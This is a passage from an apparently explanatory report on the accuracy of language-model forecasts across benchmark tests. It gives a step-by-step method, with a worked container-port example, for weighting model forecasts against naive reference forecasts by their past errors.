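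| Epidemic | New infections | Average change in other epidemics | 19 of 24 |
| Epidemic | New infections | Standard epidemic equations | 7 of 24 |

The strategy game most resembles a strategic question, because the civilisations grow fast after the saved point and do things that had barely happened before it, such as capturing cities. The best model's error on numerical forecasts in the game was almost six times the baseline's. The upper ends of the models' forecast ranges were also too low. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, instead of the expected 25%. Merrill and colleagues found the same failure in forecasts of historical measles seasons.

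The models might perform better in use than they did in this test. Lee and colleagues ran them at the lowest reasoning setting available, and the text report omits part of the saved world, so even a perfect reader could not score zero. The baseline also had data from other games, which the models did not see, so the comparison is a fair test of whether such data is worth collecting but a harsh one of the models' reasoning. The epidemic equations used only the report and still beat 17 of the 24 models.

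The models also overestimated rare events in the simulated cities, giving average forecasts of 5% to 30%, depending on the model, to events with an average true probability of 1.5%. A planner who budgets for every such forecast would overspend greatly on contingencies.

Lee and colleagues also told the models one true fact about the future of a strategy game and asked for a revised forecast. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals, because the models misjudged how far to revise. Language models had the same difficulty with share prices and economic statistics. A user can partly correct for this by recording how large a model's past revisions should have been.

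### A procedure for users

The following steps produce such a record without special software.

1. Write the question as a number with a date and a source that will settle it. If the quantity grows by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, apply the naive rules to its logarithm.
2. Compute the naive forecasts before consulting a model, test them on the past data at the horizon that matters, and keep the best one as the reference. If the question has a market price, use that, since many models do little more than copy it.
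3. Ask the language model for its forecast. Save the answer, the date and the model's version, and write down how far it departs from the reference and why.
4. When the outcome arrives, score both forecasts.
5. Combine the next pair of forecasts according to their past errors.

Suppose a port handled 500, 540, 570, 620, 650 and 700 thousand containers in six successive years. Over the last four of these years, the no-change forecast missed by an average of 40 thousand, the last-change forecast by 17.5 thousand and the mean-drift forecast by 12 thousand, so the mean-drift forecast becomes the reference. The table shows invented forecasts for the next four years, each made one year ahead.

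| Year | Mean-drift | Model | Departure | Model's reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 740 | 760 | +20 | A new terminal opens | 730 |
| 8 | 768 | 800 | +32 | A nearby port closes for repairs | 790 |
| 9 | 831 | 880 | +49 | A shipping line moves its hub here | 850 |
| 10 | 894 | 870 | −24 | New tariffs begin | 880 |

The mean-drift forecast has an average squared error of 285 and the model one of 500, so a user who had to pick one would drop the model. But in three of the four years the model departed from the reference in the right direction and simply went too far. If two forecasts have independent errors with average squares A and B, the combination with the lowest expected squared error gives the second a weight of

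A / (A + B)

Here the model's weight is 285/(285 + 500), or 0.36. Moving 36% of the way from the reference forecast to the model's would have given an average squared error of 109 over these four years, lower than that of either forecast alone.

For year 11, the mean-drift forecast is 922. If the model says 980, the combined forecast is 922 + 0.36 × 58 = 943.

The figure of 109 is too optimistic because the weight was fitted to the same four outcomes used to score it. Four outcomes are also too few to estimate the right weight precisely. A regression of the reference's errors on the model's departures from the reference gives a best weight of 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.97, so the model could be useless or could deserve to be followed almost completely. A user can narrow this interval faster by scoring many series instead of one, such as every product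 line, as long as the series do not all depend on the same events.

A language model's track record needs to come from live forecasts because the model may remember the past years on which a naive rule could be tested. A new version of the model starts with little evidence, though the weight given to its predecessor's forecasts is a reasonable first guess. Each horizon also needs its own weight, because a model that forecasts well a month ahead may add nothing at three years. Until three-year outcomes exist, planners have to set that weight by judgement, and a low one is prudent.

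The reasons are worth recording because they help sort the departures. A dated event that the past data cannot contain, such as the new terminal, resembles the code change that the models judged correctly in all 36 pairs. "Demand should remain strong" is a guess about a trend that the reference already extends. Each sort of departure should be weighted by its track record rather than by how convincing the reasons sound, since models can give plausible reasons for forecasts that came from memory.

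Planners can also use the reference forecast's past errors to set a range around the combined forecast. This range is likely to reflect the real uncertainty better than the one the model gives.

### How far to rely on them

The best argument for relying more on model forecasts is that a planner's usual alternative is human judgement, which did badly at predicting AI progress. Language models now score about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench. They also cost little, so an organisation can get forecasts for hundreds of questions that no expert would have time to consider. They do well with short histories if the field is well documented, and they can work out the effect of an announced change. In ForecastBench-Sim, more capable models were more accurate overall (rank correlation 0.86), so results from older models probably understate what the newest ones can do.

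The argument against relying on model forecasts is that almost none of this evidence concerns growth over several years. In the two long-horizon tests of growth, the strategy game and the measles records, the models' upper estimates were far too low. In the strategy game, more capable models gave barely more accurate probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.18 between capability and accuracy. Language models have also learned from text by the people who underestimated AI, and may share their assumptions. If many companies consult the same few models, they will make the same mistakes at the same time, which is worse for an industry than varied mistakes.

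Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. The company has an interest in this advice because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the advice can still be sound. As the port example shows, a less accurate forecaster can improve a combination if its errors differ from the other's. We don't know whether people and models make different errors on multi-year questions, and an organisation can find out only by recording the errors of both.

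Planners should also consider how much harm a wrong forecast would do. A plan that can change every quarter needs forecasts only at horizons where models have been tested, and the team can soon learn whether the model helps. The owner of a factory that takes five years to build must commit before the forecast can be scored. For that decision, a model is more useful for listing events that could end or speed up the trend than for producing the forecast itself. The planner can then check whether the factory would still be profitable if growth stopped, continued at its past average, or doubled.
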